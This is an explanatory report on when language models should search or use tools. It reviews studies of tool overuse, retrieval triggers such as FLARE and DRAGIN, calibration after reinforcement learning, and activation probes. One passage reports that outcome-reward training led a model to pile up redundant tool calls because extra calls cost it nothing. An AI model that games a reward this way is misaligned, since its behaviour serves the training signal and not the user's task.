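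Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October, Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reported 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Effort also seems to matter, since Artificial Analysis gives Carbon a rate of only 4% at medium effort.

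A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest overall score, 67. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have got about 12% wrong and left about 9% without a full answer, which implies a hallucination rate of a little over half. But when it gave a full answer, it was right about 87% of the time, so on average its answers were well worth giving at L = 1.

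These results show how models choose between guessing and abstaining, but not whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have searched for the facts it guessed at if it had been able to. A model that guesses readily when it has no tools might be just as ready to search if it had them.

Knowledge still helps when a model can search, because what the model knows affects the query it writes and therefore s. In the launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get nothing useful.

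### Whether models search when it helps

Researchers can't judge how well a model chooses when to use a tool without knowing how it would have done both with and without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no tool, with required tool use, and with the choice left to the model. Models given the choice decided once, before writing their answer, so the study doesn't cover lookups inside the visible answer.

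They break the decision into three parts that correspond closely to p, s and c. A model needs the tool if its unaided score is below an acceptable level. The tool's utility is the score with it minus the score without it, roughly s − p. A call is affordable if the gain exceeds the cost, and under a limit of K calls the best policy uses them for the K largest gains. Utility can't exceed the gap between the unaided score and a perfect score, so a model that already answers perfectly has nothing to gain.

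In one of their six tasks, models described 500 entities taken from real chat logs and could search the web. Another language model checked the factual claims in each description. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and the brackets give the share of questions on which the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
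| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

No model did better by choosing when to search than by always searching, though the reasons differed. Mistral never searched and lost 13 points, GPT-OSS-120B searched about half as often as it should have, and three others searched almost every time.

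Always searching raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.15, so with L = 0 it would be worthwhile as long as c, the penalty for a search, was below 0.15. For GPT-5.5, c would have to be below 0.01.

That small gain for GPT-5.5 is the net result of large effects in both directions. The best choice in hindsight scores 0.09 more than never searching, which is the total benefit of the helpful searches, and 0.08 more than always searching, which is the total damage from the harmful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the benefit is 0.20 and the damage is 0.05. On this task, the strongest model therefore had the least to gain from always searching. The hindsight scores are inflated because picking the better of two answers also rewards luck, especially for GPT-5.5, which ran with more randomness than the others.

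Wu, Lee and colleagues counted the harmful searches for GPT-OSS-120B by sorting its answers into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 or more) bands. Without search, 350 of the 500 descriptions were in the low or middle band, and searching moved 44% of those up. The other 150 were in the high band, and searching moved 48 of them, or 32%, down. Most of the 48 became partly wrong, and only three fell to the low band. Some of the 48 would probably have dropped a band on a second attempt without search.

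A search can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the bridge example, a model that correctly remembered 1931 might find a news item about the bridge reopening in 1964 with a new deck, and answer 1964 instead. The search tool in this study returned only a title, a short extract and a link for up to five pages, which makes such mix-ups easier. A tool that let models read whole pages might do less harm.

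Even a perfect tool can have a low s if the model uses it badly. On GSM-Hard, a set of maths word problems with large numbers, Llama3.2-3B had access to a calculator that never makes an arithmetic error. When the model decided for itself when to use the calculator, it used it on 97% of the problems and scored 0.02. When it could use the calculator on only 20% of them, it scored 0.14.

The models' assessments of their own knowledge were unreliable. The researchers asked each model whether it knew the answer or needed help, without mentioning a tool, and compared its reply with what it later did. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't need help, and it both overestimated and underestimated its need. Llama3.2-3B's statements had little to do with its behaviour.

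Predicting the need for a search from a model's internal activations worked better than letting the model decide. Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier on each open model's activations to predict whether the model could answer without searching. With searches allowed on 40% of the entity questions, Gemma3-27B scored 0.71 when the classifier chose the questions and 0.67 when the model did. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because it ranked all the questions by need, whereas the researchers took the model's own search decisions in order until they reached the limit.

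The classifiers they trained to predict utility were much less reliable. Utility depends on both the tool's output and the model's skill in using it, and the model's activations before the call may contain little information about either. So p in the rule is easier to estimate than s, but estimating p alone can lower a model's score. When the need classifier controlled tool calls, Mistral used the calculator on 43% of the GSM-Hard problems, up from 5%, and its score fell from 0.51 to 0.43.

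### Why models overuse tools

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) examines the tendency of models to call tools they don't need. The models called a Python interpreter while working through maths problems, so the results may not carry over fully to search. For each of 16 models, the researchers ran every problem eight times without the tool and classed it as simple if the model got it right at least half the time. They then ran it eight more times with the tool available.

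| Type of model | Simple problems, without → with tool | Complex problems, without → with tool | Calls per problem, simple / complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 93.2% → 86.4% | 16.4% → 46.0% | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2% → 89.9% | 18.3% → 29.1% | 1.42 / 1.57 |
| Other open models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 14.1% → 15.6% | 0.86 / 0.93 |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the models called the tool almost as often on problems they could solve alone as on those they couldn't. On the simple problems, the tool usually made them less accurate. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on simple problems but rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on complex ones. Zeng and colleagues think unnecessary calls fill the context with material that interferes with the model's reasoning.

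The sorting probably exaggerates both effects. It appears to use the same unaided runs that supply the "without" scores, so a problem that a model happened to get right more often than usual would count as simple and then look worse on any new attempt. But the sorting can't explain everything, because the smallest Llama model fell not only on simple problems, from 88.6% to 39.4%, but also on complex ones, from 23.2% to 8.9%, where the sorting would raise the score.

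One cause, according to Zeng and colleagues, is that models misjudge what they know. They estimated p for each problem by having the model attempt it 1,024 times without the tool, then measured how often the model called the tool at each level of p. The same estimates can supply training labels for need. The number of calls didn't fall as p rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved unaided more than 90% of the time, yet often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. The tool began to hurt Qwen3-8B's accuracy once p passed about 0.8, as the rule predicts for a free tool when s is about 0.8.

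To correct this, the researchers trained two models on pairs of solutions to the same problem, teaching them to prefer the solution with fewer calls. ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls, and its average accuracy rose by about 3 points. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls, and its average accuracy rose by about 1 point. These gains suggest that at least some of the calls the models gave up had been reducing their accuracy.

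The other cause is training with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Zeng and colleagues derive that a tool call is worth making only if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than the cost of the call, which matches the rule above with L = 0. An outcome reward sets that cost to zero, so even a call that raises the probability by 0.0001 is worth making. During reinforcement learning with this kind of reward, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem, more than the researchers estimated it could reasonably need. Further training with a penalty of 0.05 per call cut its calls per test problem from 5.1 to 1.7, with average accuracy about 1 point lower.

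This result fits the earlier point about grading, because right-or-wrong rewards made the model use its tool more. It also suggests that the two causes produce different kinds of overuse. A reward that doesn't penalize extra calls explains the redundant but harmless ones. It shouldn't train a model to make calls that lower its accuracy, since those reduce its reward. The harmful calls on simple problems therefore more likely come from misjudging p or s.

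## Using token probabilities to decide when to look something up

Whether a lookup is worthwhile depends on p, the chance that the model's unaided claim is right. Software can't observe p directly, but it can usually read the probability the model gave each token. The simplest automatic triggers treat a low token probability as a sign of a low p.

### FLARE

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built this idea into a method called FLARE, which needs no extra training. It works one sentence at a time:

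1. Search on the user's message, and have the model write the first sentence using the results.
2. Have the model draft the next sentence without any retrieved text.
3. Check every token in the draft. If each one has a probability of at least θ, keep the draft and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, turn the draft into a query and search.
5. Put the results before the user's message in place of any earlier ones, and have the model write the sentence again. Then return to step 2.

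At θ = 0 a draft never triggers a search, and at θ = 1 almost every draft does. Jiang and colleagues tuned θ on separate questions and settled on 0.8 for most of their tasks. This is a strict threshold, since a single token with a probability of 0.79 triggers a search.

FLARE checks each sentence before accepting it. If the interface hides the draft, the user never sees the errors that the check catches. But the user waits longer for each sentence that triggers a search, partly because a simple implementation has to recompute the context afterwards. FLARE also never goes back to a sentence it has accepted.

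A single unlikely token is enough to trigger a search, so long sentences trigger more searches than short ones. Suppose each token has a 3% chance of falling below θ for some harmless reason, independently of the others. A sentence of n tokens then triggers a needless search with probability 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 46% for 20 tokens and 70% for 40.

### Searching with the draft

Most earlier methods searched with text the model had already written. The test question "Why did the founder of Versus die?" shows why this often fails. The model first writes that the founder of Versus was Gianni Versace. The next sentence has to give the cause of death, but a search on the previous sentence mostly returns pages about who founded the company. A draft of the next sentence is about Versace's death, so it makes a better query even if the cause it gives is wrong.

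The wrong detail can still skew the search results. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", but Biden attended the University of Delaware. A search on that sentence may return pages about Pennsylvania. FLARE can keep the error out of the query in two ways. It can delete every token with a probability below a second threshold, β, which leaves something like "Joe Biden attended". Or it can give another model the text so far and ask for a question whose answer is the doubtful phrase, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

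The two worked about equally well in their tests, but they would differ on the bridge example, where only the second could take the bridge's name from the previous sentence.

Both depend on the wrong words having low probabilities. If the model gives the wrong word, "Pennsylvania", a high probability and "attended" a low one, FLARE searches with the error still in the query.

### Results on GPT-3.5

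Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete GPT-3.5 model, with up to 500 questions from each of four datasets. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. On both, the model wrote out its reasoning before a short final answer, so the lookups happened in something like a reasoning trace. The other two datasets were ASQA, which has ambiguous questions that need long answers, and WikiAsp, which asks for summaries of a topic. On these, the lookups were closer to happening inside the visible answer.

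The scores below are percentages of exact matches with the reference answer, except for WikiAsp, where an automatic measure rates factual consistency.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| One search at the start | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Search every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| Search every sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
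| Question decomposition | 47.8 | – | – | – |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

Question decomposition uses hand-written examples to teach the model to break a question into sub-questions, each of which triggers a search. FLARE scored higher without those examples. A variant that prompted the model to write its own search requests scored only 42.4.

FLARE's large gain was on 2WikiMultihopQA. On the two tasks with long answers, it scored about one point higher than searching once. On StrategyQA, it scored 4.4 points higher than not searching at all, but with 229 questions that is a difference of about ten answers.

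FLARE gave no significant gain on two further datasets. Replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations, average about 20 tokens, which leaves little room for a second lookup. ELI5 consists of open-ended questions that need in-depth answers, and a single search didn't help significantly on it either. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to known problems with the dataset, including the difficulty of grading its answers. The result is still worrying for lookups made during the visible answer, because ELI5's questions are more like what people ask chat systems than 2WikiMultihopQA's are.

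### Searching at fixed intervals

A system can also search without a trigger, either every few tokens or after every sentence. The two fixed-interval methods in the table used the most recent text as the query. Searching after every sentence did slightly worse on 2WikiMultihopQA than a single search at the start, although it used several times as many searches.

The query caused most of the shortfall. When Jiang and colleagues still searched after every sentence but used a draft of the next sentence as the query, the score rose from 39.0 to 48.8. FLARE with unmasked drafts also scored 48.8, and masking with β = 0.4 raised its score to 51.0. So on this dataset, the accuracy gain seems to come almost entirely from better queries, while the trigger reduced the number of searches.

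They also varied θ to see how accuracy changed with the share of sentences that triggered a search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy levelled off once about 60% of sentences triggered a search. On StrategyQA, it fell once the share passed 50%, which fits the evidence that needless searches can damage answers the model would have got right. Searching on 40–80% of sentences usually worked well, but the best share depends on the task, so someone has to tune θ for each new use.

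### What a low probability means

FLARE assumes that a low token probability often indicates missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues support this with earlier research showing that large models tend to be well calibrated, meaning that answers they give with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But a token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token next, which isn't the same as the chance that the claim is true.

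After the words "The Velmar Bridge is a", the next word could accurately be "steel", "suspension" or "long". If the model gives each a probability of one third, any choice falls far below θ = 0.8 and FLARE searches unnecessarily. But if the model has learned the wrong year from its training data and gives "1934" a probability of 0.95, FLARE accepts the sentence without searching.

Entropy, another common measure, uses all the possible next tokens and not only the one the model chose:

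H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. H is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, the three accurate words give H = log 3 ≈ 1.10. If the probability is split equally between 1931 and 1934, H = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The harmless choice of adjective therefore has higher entropy than the doubtful date. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that entropy mixes missing knowledge with ordinary randomness in wording, so it doesn't show clearly when a search would help.

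Sampling can separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. The software has the model write several continuations, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If the continuations differ only in their adjectives, they form one group with zero entropy, while an even split between 1931 and 1934 gives 0.69. According to "Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation", this takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as token entropy. It doesn't catch confident errors, because a model that wrongly writes 1934 every time has zero entropy by either measure.

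Standard uncertainty measures can also miss problems after a lookup. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they may not rise when the evidence conflicts with the model's answer. The same trigger may therefore not catch an answer that disregards the retrieved evidence.

### Adding attention

DRAGIN, which Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, introduced, tries to ignore uncertainty that doesn't matter. It gives each token tᵢ the score

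S(tᵢ) = Hᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

Hᵢ is the entropy at that token. When a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much the model draws on that earlier token. aᵢ is the largest weight that any later token gives to tᵢ. The last factor, sᵢ, is 0 for very common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. A search starts when the score passes a threshold. A date that later sentences rely on should score higher than an adjective that the model barely uses again.

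Since aᵢ depends on later tokens, the software can compute it only after the model has written some of them. When a token triggers a search, the software cuts the response back to that point, and the model continues from there with the results. The query consists of the earlier words that received the most attention from the doubtful token, in their original order. In the bridge example, the query could include "Velmar" and "Bridge" from the previous sentence.

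Su and colleagues also retested the older methods on open models, using the same prompts and search engine throughout. These are the exact-match scores on HotpotQA, another set of questions that need several facts:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.4 | 22.3 | 22.8 |
| One search at the start | 16.4 | 26.3 | 25.4 |
| Search every n tokens | 14.6 | 17.7 | 18.7 |
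| Search every sentence | 21.4 | 26.7 | 18.5 |
| FLARE | 14.9 | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| DRAGIN | 23.2 | 31.4 | 28.8 |

FLARE did worse than no search on all three models, and the same happened on IIRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. The settings may explain some of this. As θ approaches 0, FLARE turns into ordinary generation with at most one search at the start, so a well-tuned version shouldn't score less than half as much as no search, as it did on Vicuna. Even so, a method that fails this badly on a new model is hard to use without careful tuning. DRAGIN seems less sensitive, since its score on HotpotQA stayed between 29.3 and 30.4 as the threshold went from 0.3 to 1.

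To find the problem, Su and colleagues varied the trigger and the query separately. When every method used the same query, FLARE's trigger performed worst on IIRC, behind both kinds of fixed-interval trigger. When every method used DRAGIN's trigger, FLARE's queries ranked second, behind DRAGIN's. Together with the original ablations, these results suggest that FLARE's lasting contribution is the draft query and its weak part is the probability threshold.

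DRAGIN did worse than a single search on IIRC with the 13-billion-parameter Llama, and worse than not searching on StrategyQA with the smaller Llama. It also needs the model's attention weights, which companies generally don't expose for closed models. Because it multiplies its three factors, a confident error with near-zero entropy still scores near zero.

### Agreement between samples

*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's internal states to measure agreement between its samples. Before each reasoning step, the model generates 20 continuations from the same context, and the software records the middle layer's vector at the final token of each. It then computes the determinant of a matrix of similarities between these vectors. The determinant is small when the vectors point in nearly the same direction and grows as they spread out, and a large value triggers a search. Comparing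 vectors avoids counting two wordings of the same fact as a disagreement.

In one SeaKR example, the model had to work out whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. It drafted 7 July 1929 as Jodorowsky's date of birth, but the samples differed enough to trigger a search. SeaKR then had the model try each search result and kept the one that reduced the model's uncertainty the most. This was the second result, which gave the correct date, 17 February 1929.

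With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, SeaKR scored 30.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 22.4 for DRAGIN, 14.3 for FLARE and 14.6 with no search. But its trigger for searching explains little of that lead. When Yao and colleagues made SeaKR search at every step and changed nothing else, its score on a sample of 500 questions fell only from 31.4 to 29.0, and on HotpotQA from 27.4 to 26.8. Replacing the internal measure with an ordinary entropy measure lowered the scores by only 1.4 and 1.2 points. With 500 questions, gaps this small could easily be chance. Most of SeaKR's advantage over FLARE must come from other parts of the system, such as how it chooses among search results.

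Generating 20 continuations takes about as long as generating one if the hardware runs them in parallel, but it still uses far more computation.

### Whether the triggers detect missing knowledge

A system can score well with a poor trigger if its searches are good enough. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, therefore measured the two separately. They ran 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight of the methods were published systems such as FLARE and DRAGIN. The other 27 were general measures of uncertainty, which they used more simply. The model answers the question once, and if its uncertainty is high, the system runs one search and the model answers again. Mean entropy, for example, averages the entropy over all the tokens in the first answer.

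To judge the triggers, they tested how well each method's uncertainty predicted whether the model would get a question wrong without searching. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen one it gets right. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the table, Natural Questions represents simple questions and 2WikiMultihopQA represents those that take several steps. Each score is the percentage of responses that contain the right answer.

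| Method | Natural Questions: score (searches) | AUC | 2WikiMultihopQA: score (searches) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 (0) | – | 31.8 (0) | – |
| Always search once | 49.6 (1) | – | 37.4 (1) | – |
| Search at every step | 47.8 (2.70) | – | 45.4 (4.38) | – |
| FLARE | 45.0 (2.07) | 0.59 | 42.4 (2.85) | 0.62 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 (2.24) | 0.57 | 45.6 (2.92) | 0.46 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 (1.00) | 0.64 | 39.8 (2.44) | 0.37 |
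| Mean entropy | 49.8 (0.88) | 0.62 | 37.8 (0.93) | 0.68 |

On the simple questions, mean entropy with at most one search did better than any of the three more elaborate systems. On 2WikiMultihopQA, repeated searching clearly helped, but the sophisticated timing didn't add much accuracy. DRAGIN scored 45.6, compared with 45.4 for searching at every step, though it made about a third fewer searches.

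DRAGIN's AUC on 2WikiMultihopQA was slightly below chance, even though it had the best score. This isn't quite a fair test, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues judged whole questions, while DRAGIN chooses when to retrieve within a response. A trigger could find the right sentence to check without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. Still, SeaKR's uncertainty estimates work well on some simple datasets, with an AUC of 0.77 on SQuAD and 0.78 on TriviaQA, but its AUC falls to 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA. None of the triggers in the table is reliable enough to control retrieval across different kinds of question.

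Some requests call for a search however sure the model is. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a benchmark with four balanced sets of 8,000 requests, each testing one reason to search or not:

- The user explicitly asks for research.
- The request depends on facts, unlike a request for a poem.
- The answer changes over time, as with the name of Google's chief executive.
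- The model doesn't know the answer.

FLARE's confidence trigger made the right decision 56.5% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 57.2% with a 13-billion-parameter one. Guessing would score 50%. Confidence is the wrong signal for most of these cases, because a model can assign high probability to the name of an executive who has since left and low probability to every line of a poem. But FLARE scored only 53.6% with the smaller model on the last set, even though its trigger should suit that set best. Cheng and colleagues scored 85.3% overall with probes that read the model's internal activations, though they trained the probes on similar data.

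### After reinforcement learning

Most of these tests used models from 2022 to 2024. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which can make token probabilities less informative.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. They took the probability of the token that states the final choice as the model's confidence, then computed the expected calibration error. This measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

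ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%. Its calibration error fell only slightly, from 16.8 to 14.8 points, and most of its confidence values remained close to 1. Fine-tuning on the correct choices cut the error to 6.0 points, with an accuracy of 81.3%. However, the fine-tuned models answered without a reasoning trace, so the two setups differ in more than the training method.

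The reasoning trace may be the bigger problem for lookups. Yaldiz and colleagues found that the token stating the choice only repeats a decision the model already made in its reasoning. If a model is uncertain between 1931 and 1934 in its trace and settles on 1934, it then copies "1934" into the visible answer with a probability near 1. A FLARE-style check on the visible answer would miss that uncertainty, so the check would have to run in the trace, at the point where the model first chose the year.

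In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same question. The model's reasoning improved, but its overconfidence got worse. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of the calibration error that counts only overconfident groups rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

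Ma and colleagues argue that this certainty follows from the reward. Training maximises the total probability of all correct responses, and they claim that the best solution always puts all the probability on one response. But if a question has two correct responses, giving each a probability of 0.5 also brings the total to 1. The reward allows the model to become this certain but doesn't require it, so something else in the training must be causing it.

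The training algorithm may be one cause of overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict uncertain outcomes, including those of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, left them well calibrated. GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, and removing that step fixed the overconfidence. Developers can also reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains the model to state a numerical confidence after its reasoning and scores that number as well as the answer, which improved both accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues reward the stated confidence separately, and reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. Both methods produce the number only after the reasoning ends, so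 it could help the model decide whether to search before writing its visible answer, but not during the reasoning.

None of these experiments ran a lookup trigger. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested one on a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, so the results are indirect evidence about the effects of that training. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two to four steps to answer, the model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 48.7 with no search, 59.4 with one search at the start and 62.3 with FLARE. Searching after every sentence raised the score to 65.4, but used 3.4 searches per question and took 18.7 seconds, compared with 2.8 searches and 16.9 seconds for FLARE.

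Guo and colleagues' own system scored 71.2 with 1.8 searches in 14.1 seconds. It decides whether to search at the end of each reasoning step, which averages 127 tokens, based on the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in that step, and whether three alternative continuations agree. It doesn't use token probabilities. Removing the stated confidence lowered the score by 2.8 points, more than removing either of the other signals. When they replaced the combined signal with random timing and kept the rest of the system, the score dropped to 62.7, about the same as FLARE's. Because their system also writes better queries than FLARE, FLARE's timing may be somewhat better than random, but its probability threshold gave no clear advantage on this model.

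## Using a model's internal states to decide when to look something up

Token probabilities show only the last step of a model's computation. Earlier steps produce thousands of activations at every layer, which can hold information that the probabilities don't. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from the activations, such as whether the model will get a question wrong.

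### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many questions and give each one a label, for instance 1 if the model gets it wrong unaided and 0 if it gets it right. For each question, they save the activations at a chosen layer and token as a vector h. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

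P(label = 1) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model doesn't change. The further h lies in the direction of w, the higher the probability.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a linear probe because it can recover only what the activations already encode in linear form. A probe with several layers might work out the answer itself, so its success would reveal less about the model. The linear probe is also fast, taking less than half a millisecond once the activations are available.

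A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses that information. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that detected hallucinations with about 80% accuracy. Removing it during generation didn't prevent them, because the signal reappeared in later layers.

Researchers test a probe on questions it didn't train on. Plain accuracy can mislead if one label is much more common, since a probe could score well by always choosing it. One alternative is AUC, also written AUROC. Another is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

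MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. An MCC of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

### Which questions need a tool

Whether a question needs a tool depends on the model, since one model may easily answer a question that another can't. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured this need separately for each of four open models. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a question as needing a tool for that model if any answer was wrong.

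This test is strict because it requires a correct answer in all ten runs. A model that answers correctly with probability p passes with probability p¹⁰, which is 60% for p = 0.95 and under 1% for p = 0.6. A question is equally likely to get either label at p ≈ 0.93. On TruthfulQA, raising the number of runs from 5 to 15 increased the average share of questions labeled as needing a tool from 22.5% to 31.4%. The test measures need but not utility, since it doesn't check whether a tool would help.

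Cheng and colleagues then gave the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to sums with dozens of terms. They also gave the models a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The table compares each model's tool calls with its measured need for the tools.

| Model and task | Needed calls made | Calls made that were unneeded | Need and action differ |
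|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 76% | 78% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 30% | 66% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 26% | 44% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 25% | 53% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 32% | 61% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 40% | 65% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 43% | 55% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 26% | 64% | 32.8% |

Qwen3-8B needed a search on 215 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions but made one on only 69 of them (32%). It searched on 177 questions, 108 of which (61%) it had answered correctly in all ten unaided runs. The 146 missed searches and 108 unneeded ones amount to 254 mismatches, or 31.1% of all questions. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between needing a search and making one was only 0.15.

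On TruthfulQA, a model that never searched would have had a mismatch only on the 215 questions that needed a search, or 26.3% of the total. All four models had higher mismatch rates than that. This doesn't make never searching a good policy, because the mismatch rate counts missed and unneeded searches equally, and a missed search may well do more harm.

The models also didn't consistently overuse or underuse tools. Qwen3-8B made 1,526 unneeded calculator calls and missed only 140 needed ones, but on TruthfulQA it skipped needed searches more often than it made unneeded ones.

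### From registering a need to acting on it

These mismatches could arise because the model's activations don't encode the need for a tool, or because they do but the model doesn't act on it. To distinguish these explanations, Cheng and colleagues used the model's activations on the question to train two probes, one to predict whether a tool was needed and the other to predict whether the model would call it.

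On arithmetic, the need probe reached an MCC above 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers in most of the models. On TruthfulQA, it passed 0.4 in far fewer places, mainly in the Llama models. The action probe passed 0.4 almost everywhere. Asking the models directly whether they needed a tool was less informative. Qwen3-8B's yes-or-no answers had an MCC of 0.20 on arithmetic and 0.05 on TruthfulQA, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question.

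The researchers then compared the directions of the two probes, w_need and w_action, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (w_need · w_action) / (|w_need| × |w_action|)

The cosine between the two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case moving the activations along one has no effect on the other probe's score. In some models the directions partly matched in the middle layers. But the cosine was close to zero at the last token of the question in the late layers, which determine how the response begins. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the cosine at the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

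Cheng and colleagues take the small cosine as an explanation of why models don't act on a need that can be detected in their activations. It is consistent with a disconnect between need and action but doesn't establish the cause. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer at each token, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular. The TruthfulQA probes were also trained on only about 570 questions, so many different directions would have fitted the labels equally well.

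There is better evidence that the action direction affects behaviour. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along it produced a tool call in at least 98% of the cases where the model had missed one. For Qwen3-8B, the figure was 100% on arithmetic but 66% on TruthfulQA. The need direction was not tested this way, because no output directly shows whether the model has registered a need.

Finally, they compared each question's measured need with the need probe's prediction and the model's action. In most of the mismatches, the probe was right and the model did the opposite. These errors were common even when the probe gave a probability close to 0 or 1, so borderline cases don't explain them.

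Software used the probe as a trigger, forcing a tool call when the probe predicted a need for one and blocking the call when it didn't. The results below come from questions the probe wasn't trained on, except in the last column, which uses the full question sets.

| Model and task | Mismatch, model decides | Mismatch, probe decides | Mismatch if the model never called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
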